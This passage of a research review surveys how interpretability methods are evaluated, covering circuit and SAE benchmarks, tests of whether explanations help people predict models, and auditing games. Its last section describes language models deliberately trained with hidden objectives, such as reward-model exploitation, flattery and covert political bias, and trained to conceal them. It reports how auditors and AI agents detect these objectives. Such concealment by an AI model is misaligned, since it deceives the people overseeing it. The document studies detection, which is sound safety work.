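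| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. The information flow routes method keeps connections where one component's output resembles the next one's input, without any intervention.

The last column is the only one scored against a known circuit. It measures how often a method ranks a connection in that circuit above one outside it. Attribution patching with integrated gradients on the inputs did best overall on the benchmark, but here it only tied with information flow routes, which did worse than random circuits on two of the other tests. Patching each connection and measuring the effect exactly, instead of estimating it, scored 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples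 for this slow method, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. Results from one small model are weak evidence against the ranking, but they give some reason to doubt that a good CMD means a method has found the right connections.

CMD also depends mostly on large circuits, because it gives every percentage point of connections equal weight. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 5 percent of the connections and everything from 10 percent up would get a good CMD of about 0.075. Someone who wants a readable diagram would care far more about the small circuits.

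### Finding a single concept

In the second track, researchers write down an algorithm that the network might use. For $17 + 25$, the algorithm might add 7 and 5, carry a 1 and get 42. The researchers then look for the part of the activations that represents the carried digit, and replace it with the corresponding part from $30 + 47$, which has no carry. If they have found the right part, the network should now answer 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

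These are some of the results, averaged over layers:

| What the evaluators swap | Position of the correct science answer, Gemma-2 | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | Carried digit, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned from the swaps | 76 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected raw dimensions | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 54 | 64 | 38 |
| All the activations at that position | 43 | 48 | 35 |

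(The continent test comes from RAVEL, an older benchmark that MIB includes in this track.)

The method in the top row, distributed alignment search, has an advantage because it learns its directions from the algorithm under test. The comparison between SAE features and raw dimensions is fairer, since in both cases a learned mask chooses which ones to swap. Averaged over layers, SAE features did worse than raw dimensions in all 16 comparisons, though in a few by only one or two points. This is a poor result for a method that should separate concepts better than raw dimensions. However, it covers only two public sets of SAEs and only concepts that researchers had already named, while much of the appeal of SAEs is that they might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for.

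No method did well on the carried digit. Mueller and colleagues say that these models may not represent it, which is plausible because Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of carrying in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a low score means that the method failed or that there was nothing to find.

### Gains in the shared task

A common benchmark should let researchers build on one another's work, and there is some evidence that MIB does. The BlackboxNLP workshop used it for a competition that attracted four teams and ten methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later used MIB's circuit track to test a new attribution method on Llama 3.1, and took the older methods' results from the MIB paper.

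The largest gains in the competition were in finding concepts. On Llama-3.1, adding a simple non-linear step to distributed alignment search raised the average score from 75 to 84 for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. The step did not help with the carried digit. Arad and colleagues say that the gains need further checks, because a flexible enough non-linear method can learn to compute a concept itself and can therefore locate almost any concept, including ones that the model doesn't have.

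In the circuit track, averaging several methods' scores and filtering out connections with unstable effects both helped. CMD mostly improved by only about 0.01, partly because earlier methods already scored close to zero on several tasks. Results also varied between tasks. The team that filtered out unstable connections raised CPR on the names task with Llama-3.1 from 2.08 to 2.39, but its CMD on colour questions with the same model was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 an existing method had reached. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric.

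### What circuit scores leave out

A method that found the right components would get full marks on MIB's circuit track even if it didn't explain what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test whether methods can locate a circuit, and that hardly anyone has benchmarked explanations of its parts.

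Because MIB scores each task separately, it also cannot detect a circuit that matters equally for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models and then disabled them. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. With a second discovery method, the gap was 5.4 points. These circuits may be necessary for the task, but they reveal little about how the model does that specific task. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.56 for the first method's circuits for two different tasks.

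Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they changed from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 percent of any one example's circuit.

A faithfulness score can rank the worse of two circuits higher, even when both are the same size and are meant to explain the same task. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, scored circuits by how closely their output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked how often each circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the discovery method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the model less often. The researchers attribute this partly to replacing everything outside the circuit, which gives the components inside it unusual inputs.

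Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals. The check on new prompts also replaces activations outside the circuit, so it isn't an independent standard. But the choice of replacement had a very large effect. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of variants of a published circuit for a task about comparing years. The worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 4.4 percent of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53.4 percent when they were zeros. MIB specifies which replacements to use, which makes its scores repeatable but doesn't show that those replacements are the right ones.

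### SAEBench and its audit

Barez and colleagues list several other benchmarks for work on internals, each with its own scope. AxBench, for example, tests how well methods steer a model towards a concept. SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, compares SAEs with one another. These are its main measures of quality:

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Whether a classifier can detect a concept, such as a profession, from a few SAE features |
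| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing features for a misleading cue makes a biased classifier less biased |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing features for one concept damages its classifier and spares the others |
| Automated interpretation | Whether a language model can use a feature's label to predict where it is active |
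| RAVEL | Whether swapping features changes one fact and leaves related facts alone |

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited these metrics in three ways. The simplest was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The sae-probes scores varied by about 0.2 percent. TPP scores averaged 0.094 with 50 features removed, but if two SAEs were each scored once, their scores would have to differ by 0.083 before anyone could be confident that one was better.

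Chanin's second check used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so that the quality of an SAE could be calculated. Across 35 SAEs, sparse probing with four features had a rank correlation of 0.76 with how well the SAE's directions matched the true ones, on tasks about single features that the SAEs were large enough to learn. The correlation for TPP was −0.03 at its standard setting. For SCR, it was 0.65 at the standard setting but −0.64 when SCR removed 500 features, which means that better SAEs tended to get worse scores at that setting. Even at the standard setting, SCR gave a perfect SAE, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

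The third check tracked SAEs through training. With 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

The remaining metrics had trouble telling similar SAEs apart. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each and calculated 34 scores, many of which were the same metric at different settings. Only seven scores distinguished the variants better than chance. Four of the seven measure reconstruction, and the other three are sae-probes at two settings and one part of RAVEL. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 for four very different SAEs but 0.08 for the similar variants.

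0.08 isn't proof that the metrics are bad, because we would expect the scores to disagree about which variant was best if the variants were about equally good. But most new SAE designs are small changes to existing ones, so metrics need to distinguish between similar variants. On several metrics, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs, so a researcher who trained each variant once would mostly be reporting luck. Passing the audit also doesn't establish that a metric works on a language model. Chanin could compare metrics with ground truth only on artificial data, and could not test automated interpretation or RAVEL there because they need real text or a real model.

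Reconstruction is the most stable of these scores, but improving it can make features less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raised the number of features an SAE could use at once from 32 to 128. The reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89 in their largest dictionaries, but across all the dictionary sizes they tried, the chance that a rare feature stayed active when the text was paraphrased also fell, from 64.5 to 49.7 percent. An auditor who relies on a rare feature to detect some behaviour might prefer the SAE with the worse reconstruction.

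### SAEs with random parts

A metric that recognises good SAEs should give low scores to SAEs that have learned little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by giving each feature a random direction and letting training move it only slightly, so that its cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. These partly random SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones:

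| Score (high is better) | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gap in sparse probing may be noise. Chanin found that, for a similar SAE, the scores from two single runs of the same test had to be about 0.035 apart before the difference was reliable.

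However, these partly random SAEs could still have learned a good deal about the network, so a high score wouldn't necessarily mean the metric is flawed. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction can also have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that start. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's activations typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The part of the SAE that determines when each feature is active was also trained freely.

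Results were more mixed for the stricter baselines, in which one half of the SAE stayed completely random. With the directions frozen, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and causal editing to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training does improve these two scores. It did not improve sparse probing. At one setting, SAEs with frozen random directions scored 0.70, the same as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

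These results show that a good score on the usual metrics doesn't establish that an SAE has found the features a network uses, though trained SAEs may still have found them. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining 71 percent of the variation, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. That is discouraging, but the data packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, and nobody knows whether real networks pack features that densely. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest that anyone proposing a new SAE should show that it clearly beats their baselines.

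### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had run so many comparisons without correcting for them that some came out positive by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that analyses of neural networks have a similar problem. They gave 300 film reviews to an untrained language model with random weights. A probe could still use the model's activations to predict better than chance whether a review was positive.

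They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher first states three things: which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure errors. For a circuit, the questions might be what happens to the answer when various components take their values from another prompt. If $\mu$ is the distribution of questions $q$, $q(N)$ the true answer for the network, $S_e(q)$ the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, and $D$ the error measure, the best explanation minimises

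$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\bigl[D\bigl(q(N), S_e(q)\bigr)\bigr].$$

MIB's score for finding concepts fits this form, since it counts how often an algorithm correctly predicts the result of a swap. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to add a measure of uncertainty, for example by repeating the analysis on resampled data or with new seeds. They should also run the same method on alternatives where the claimed explanation should not hold, such as a network with random weights, a partly trained network or shuffled labels. If $b$ of $B$ random alternatives score at least as well as the real network, then

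$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}.$$

With 20 alternatives, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Many of these checks reuse saved activations or need only one more run of the model, so they take little compute even for large models.

This would address several of the problems above. Error bars would show when a small lead on a leaderboard could be due to chance, and Chanin's comparison of repeated runs is already a test of this kind. Comparisons with random alternatives would identify probes that work just as well on an untrained network.

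Beating a random-weights baseline shows only that a result depends on training, which Méloux and colleagues call "a very low bar". Stricter baselines are more informative, but the choice of baseline can decide the outcome. For example, on causal editing, trained SAEs clearly beat SAEs with frozen random directions but not SAEs whose directions could move a little.

Better statistics also cannot produce a unique explanation where several fit equally well, as with the 45,543 explanations of the small XOR network. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the whole set. This is more honest than presenting one explanation as the answer, but it may not help an auditor if the explanations disagree about what the model will do next. Testing a wider range of interventions can shrink the set, but nobody knows in advance which ones will separate the remaining candidates.

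The proposal could also make different kinds of explanation comparable. Researchers could use a circuit, a list of SAE features and a paragraph of prose to predict the results of the same interventions, and score the predictions with the same error measure. They would have to agree on the questions, a choice the framework deliberately leaves to them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, and ask only that the choice be public. They also exclude studies of what people understand from an explanation, so a circuit could predict the result of every intervention correctly and still be no use to the person reading it.

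## Do explanations help people predict or correct a model?

People usually want an explanation so that they can do something with it, such as anticipate a model's next answer or notice when an answer is wrong. Researchers can test this directly. In a simulatability test, an observer, who may be a person or another model, predicts a model's outputs with and without the explanation. The score is the gain in accuracy:

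$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}.$$

Testing whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behavior requires no access to the model's internals, and it can score heat maps, circuits and written explanations on the same scale. But the scores depend heavily on who makes the predictions and what they have to predict, which makes the test less suitable as a uniform standard.

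### Explanations that give away the answer

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, and an observer who sees only the questions guesses 60 of its answers correctly. The observer is then also shown the model's explanations, such as "B is the best choice because it fits the question better than the others". The observer now gets all 100 right because the explanations state the answers, but learns nothing about how the model chooses.

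Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. They split the explanations into those from which an observer can name the answer without seeing the question, and the rest. They then calculate the gain in each group and take the plain average of the two. Suppose 90 of our 100 explanations give away the answer:

| Explanation | Questions | Correct without it | Correct with it | Gain |
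|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives away the answer | 90 | 54 | 90 | 40 points |
| Does not | 10 | 6 | 5 | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 60 | 95 | 35 points |

The adjusted score is $(40 - 10)/2 = 15$ points instead of 35. That is still too high, because the 40 points in the first group could come entirely from reading the answer. But the adjustment did expose a problem in one of the researchers' experiments. An observer with explanations predicted 93.7 percent of a model's outputs, yet the adjusted score was −15.8, because the explanations that didn't give away the answer tended to mislead the observer.

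Evaluators can't just discard the explanations that give away the answer, because that could mean discarding most of them. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85 percent of the time in one dataset and 97 percent in another.

### Asking about a different question

A cleaner solution is to explain the model's answer to one question and then ask the observer to predict its answer to an altered version. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. The observer sees the model's original answer with or without the explanation, so an explanation that only repeats that answer adds nothing. In the example above, "B is the best choice" would now score about zero.

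Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early version of this test with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted how small neural networks would classify film reviews and people's incomes, before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation. In one test, they predicted the output for an altered input. In the other, they studied 16 explained examples and then made predictions about new ones, which also kept the explanations from giving away the answers. Half of the networks' predictions were wrong, so that students could not succeed by guessing the true label.

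LIME raised the students' accuracy in predicting the model's output by 11 points on the income data. A method that shows the most similar known example raised it by 9.5 points on altered inputs. No other gain among Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons was statistically significant. About one in 20 would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if no method helped, so two successes are modest evidence. The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and there was no sign that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions by the students.

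Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the approach to written explanations. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In one real case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people in Muslim-majority countries rarely eat pork. But it answered no when the researchers asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

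Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions matched what people expected from its explanations 81 to 84 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent for GPT-3.5. This score had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how convincing people found the explanations. The study didn't measure how well people would have guessed without the explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped.

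### Self-explanations that improve prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that comparison and tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model would read a short description of a patient, decide whether the patient had heart disease, and explain its decision. Five other language models then predicted its decision about a second patient, whose record differed in at most two features. Most of the 7,000 pairs of cases came from real records, so the second cases were realistic.

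A gain of 9 points means more if the observer started at 90 percent than at 50, so Mayne and colleagues divide it by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

An increase in accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, for example, is a normalised gain of $0.09/0.30 = 0.30$, or 30 percent. Self-explanations helped for all 18 models, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 percent, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The normalised gains also varied by subject, from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes.

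Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations helped observers more in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the explanations from unrelated models produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit apparently came from a sensible account of why any model might give that answer.

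### People gain confidence faster than accuracy

All the observers in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, instead asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. The volunteers were right 61.4 percent of the time without explanations and 63.4 percent with them. That difference is about 15 more correct guesses out of 700, which may well be chance.

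Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase might have come from considering the same question twice, since the explanations always came second. But the participants' notes show that explanations could mislead them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of an explanation that persuades without revealing what determines the model's next answer.

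### Catching wrong answers

Many users already have a model's answer and need to decide whether to believe it, rather than predict it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied this decision with 125 high-school graduates in five groups of 25. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, to questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The questions were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve.

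| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations improve their judgement. Their table supports this less strongly than they suggest. Participants who saw the full reasoning accepted many more correct answers than those who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was as large as in the group shown arguments on both sides. One-sided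 arguments increased acceptance of wrong answers by only about four judgements in 100.

The study offers better evidence of over-reliance in how people responded to explanations they liked. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers, and 43.9 percent of the answers they accepted were wrong. (They may have liked the reasoning partly because they already believed the answer.)

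*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including incorrect ones. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones, perhaps because they give people something to check besides the model's own argument.

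### Why the results are hard to compare

Comparing these studies doesn't show which explanations work best, because the studies differ in almost every respect that affects the score. The observers were computer-science students, volunteers, high-school graduates and language models. Some predicted an output, while others judged whether it was true. *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* cites a meta-analysis in which the benefit of explanations ranged from none at all to very large, and warns that an explanation that helps in one setting may not help in another.

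How much explanations can improve predictions depends on the test questions, even within one study. Before seeing any explanations, Hong and Roth's participants correctly predicted 82 percent of GPT-4's answers when the alteration changed a word such as "all" to "some", but only 36 percent when it reversed an assumption in the question. Explanations therefore had much more room to help on questions with a reversed assumption.

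The share of wrong answers can also change which explanation looks best. In Palod and colleagues' study, full reasoning and two-sided arguments led to the same overall accuracy, 60.4 percent. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same but the model were right 90 percent of the time, participants with the full reasoning would be right about 72 percent of the time, and those with two-sided arguments about 66 percent. If the model were right only 20 percent of the time, two-sided arguments would lead to higher accuracy than full reasoning, 56 percent compared with 52. With the 90-percent model, participants who accepted every answer without reading any explanation would be more accurate than either group, at 90 percent.

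Using language models in place of human participants makes large studies affordable, but it may change the result. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, averaged over the models being explained. People's accuracy rose by 2 points on the GPT-4 subset. The language model's guesses matched people's only about 60 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers.

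Chen and colleagues found, more encouragingly, that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. However, their annotators had passed a qualifying exam and had the narrower task of judging whether an explanation logically implied an answer to the new question. A language model may be a reasonable substitute for a trained annotator applying a rule but not for an ordinary reader making a guess.

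### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

If no test can settle whether an explanation is faithful, evaluators could instead judge how useful it is. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that self-explanations are highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very useful. They want evaluators to judge actionability, meaning how much an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them.

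They describe three uses. A language model could translate technical explanations, such as attribution scores, into terms that non-experts understand. It could give a decision-maker arguments to weigh, for example by setting out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leaving the choice to a doctor. Or several models could argue for different positions, so a group considers more possibilities before it decides.

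Researchers could test each use differently. For the doctor, they could compare decisions made with the explanation, without it and with a simpler one, and measure accuracy, time, workload and how often the doctor overrides good advice. Herrewijnen and colleagues run no experiments, but what they have in mind is close to the two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' study. The participants shown those arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers.

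This proposal has a clear advantage over most faithfulness metrics, because a hospital can observe whether its doctors make better diagnoses. Its results do not carry over to other explanations and settings, since an explanation that helps a doctor may be useless to a patient. Herrewijnen and colleagues would probably accept this limitation, because they want evaluations to consider the audience's expertise.

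### Useful explanations that misstate the reasons

An explanation can help people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlighted punctuation whenever it was wrong, would do very well in a test of users' decisions. In Palod and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided arguments after a different model, DeepSeek-R1, had answered. Participants still rated those arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, at 83 percent of responses, compared with 56.5 percent for the full reasoning.

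Whether an explanation must accurately describe how the model reached its answer depends on its use. A doctor who wants to know if a diagnosis is right can check the cited symptoms against the patient, and a good argument would be equally useful if another model had written it. But someone who wants to know whether the model relied on the patient's race needs a true account of what the model did.

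Prediction tests catch some false explanations but not all. Suppose a model rejects loan applicants because of their postcode, but its explanation cites low income. If income and postcode point to the same decision for 95 percent of applicants, the explanation correctly predicts 95 percent of the model's decisions. It would still mislead an applicant who got a better-paid job, reapplied from the same address and was rejected again. Altered cases drawn from real records would include few such applicants, although an evaluator who suspected the postcode could construct them.

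An explanation can also be faithful without helping people predict what the model will do. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but nobody could predict its behavior by reading them.

Herrewijnen and colleagues anticipate the objection. They call actionability a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it", and write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong for the doctor checking symptoms, but it is right for the loan applicant. Even if an experiment showed that loan officers make better decisions on average with the model's explanations, the rejected applicant would still not know what to change. Their proposal therefore still depends on testing faithfulness, the problem it was meant to get around, and they argue in the same paper that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for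 self-explanations.

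## Do explanation tools help auditors find hidden behaviour?

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model can't easily tell whether the model is sound or the audit missed something. Researchers address this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a particular flaw and investigators who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. The first group can then check the investigators' answer against the flaw it planted, a ground truth that tests of explanations usually lack.

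An auditing game provides ground truth about the model's behaviour, but not about the accuracy of any single explanation. A tool does well if it leads investigators to the flaw, even if part of its output is false, because they can check a lead by questioning the model and drop it if they find no evidence for it.

### The hidden-objective exercise

Anthropic published the best-known of these games in March 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers trained a version of Claude to put high scores from reward models (programs that rate a model's answers during training) ahead of what people wanted. They taught it that reward models have 52 biases, all of them invented, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model acted on these biases but hid its objective when asked about it.

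Four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send queries and read the answers, and it failed despite extensive efforts.

Four teams is a small sample, and the successful teams could both look inside the network and search its training data, so the result doesn't show whether searching the data would have been enough. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) revealed features that were active when the model seemed to be considering its objective, even on innocent requests. Another technique, which didn't use activations, was to have the model write the user's next message. The model had learned to keep its objective secret only in its role as the assistant, so the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed the objective.

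Later work suggests that the SAE's usefulness depended heavily on its training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a follow-up in which AI investigators could win with an SAE trained on text that included the documents about the invented biases, but failed with one trained on text without them. They worry that the SAE may have worked largely as a search engine for incriminating documents, which an outside auditor would rarely have.

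### Replaying the game with AI investigators

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also vary in skill, and few are expert enough to take part. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* instead used AI agents, which could start afresh as often as needed. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13 percent of runs. Its main weakness was fixing on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. The researchers concluded that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to finding the objective. Because they had used this game to develop the agent, its success rate on an unfamiliar model could well be lower.

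Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game to compare SAEs with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. They trained both tools on general text that did not mention the invented biases. To win, an investigator had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models. Investigators with the natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations, and found the habit described as a known reward-model bias. SAEs found features for individual habits but not for the motive, and did not reliably raise the success rate.

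This is the best evidence so far that reading activations can reveal a motive that an auditor could not find by searching documents. But the researchers had help that a real auditor would lack, because they read the layer where earlier research had located the motive. They had also extended the marking scheme to credit evidence from inside the model. That change is reasonable, because the old scheme undervalued such evidence, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones. The tool also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that investigators found.

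Investigators sometimes did worse with more access. Those who could search only the text from the model's initial training did better than those who could search the data from every stage. The group with more access seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from the later stages, so they mostly searched there and missed the revealing documents.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the flawed model on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. On the original model, the simulated-user technique had produced relevant information in 1.2 percent of samples, and having the model continue a description of the assistant had done so in 11.4 percent. Both rates were close to zero on the rebuilt model. A public SAE looked more promising because one of its features was active when the model exploited many different biases,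 from needless decimal points to film recommendations. But in the ordinary version of Llama, that feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. An auditor could therefore easily have overlooked it, though nobody ran an auditing game to test this.

### AuditBench

A technique can work on one flawed model and fail on a close copy, so a fair test needs many models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, each a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary conversations. Others depend on the situation. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

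The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with invented documents that describe it, and in others with example conversations that demonstrate it. They also gave each model one of two levels of resistance to admitting the behaviour. With 14 behaviours, that gives $14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$ models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In every configuration, it could chat with the model under investigation and set that model's system prompt. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each model and configuration, or 896 times per configuration.

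Seven of the extra tools needed no access to activations. Three let the investigator write the start of the model's answer, have the model write the user's message, or have the model continue plain text outside the chat format. Another three did the same things but used a second language model, which wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. The seventh provided transcripts from Petri, an automated tester of model behaviour.

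The five white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts activations partway through the network into predictions of the next token. The published success rates for individual tools include these:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, prompts generated automatically | 58.0% |
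| Writing the user's message, prompts generated automatically | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer, prompts generated automatically | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, prompts left to the investigator | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped clearly with only one of the four groups of models:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Reluctance to confess | Ordinary chat | Average with a white-box tool | Change (points) |
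|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 40.2% | 46.9% | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | 33.5% | 34.4% | +0.9 |
| Documents | Stronger | – | – | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | – | – | −3.8 |

The groups are the same size, so these changes average out to almost exactly zero. Steering towards honesty did so badly that this average slightly understates how well the other four white-box tools did. Those four averaged about 39 percent across all the models, slightly better than ordinary chat but far below the best black-box tools. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering were the strongest, while SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group.

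No tool helped much with the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and were less likely to confess. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat on this group, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Having a model continue plain text worked best on models that had learned from documents, with success rates of 86.6 and 82.6 percent. This is unsurprising, because these models learned their behaviour from plain text.

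Some tools did much better on individual models than on average. One model in the easiest group was sceptical of regulation when users discussed specific AI laws. Ordinary chat revealed this in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, the investigator saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 runs. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two automated black-box tools. For the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. But when the two less reluctant versions were made to write users' messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 for the other.

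### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons for what they call the tool-to-agent gap, the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an investigator does with it.

Investigators often fail to use a tool, or use it badly. Haiku never used plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The automated version of this tool reliably revealed certain behaviours in the document-trained models, but investigators who had to write their own prompts found the same behaviours only about 15 percent of the time. When Haiku could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

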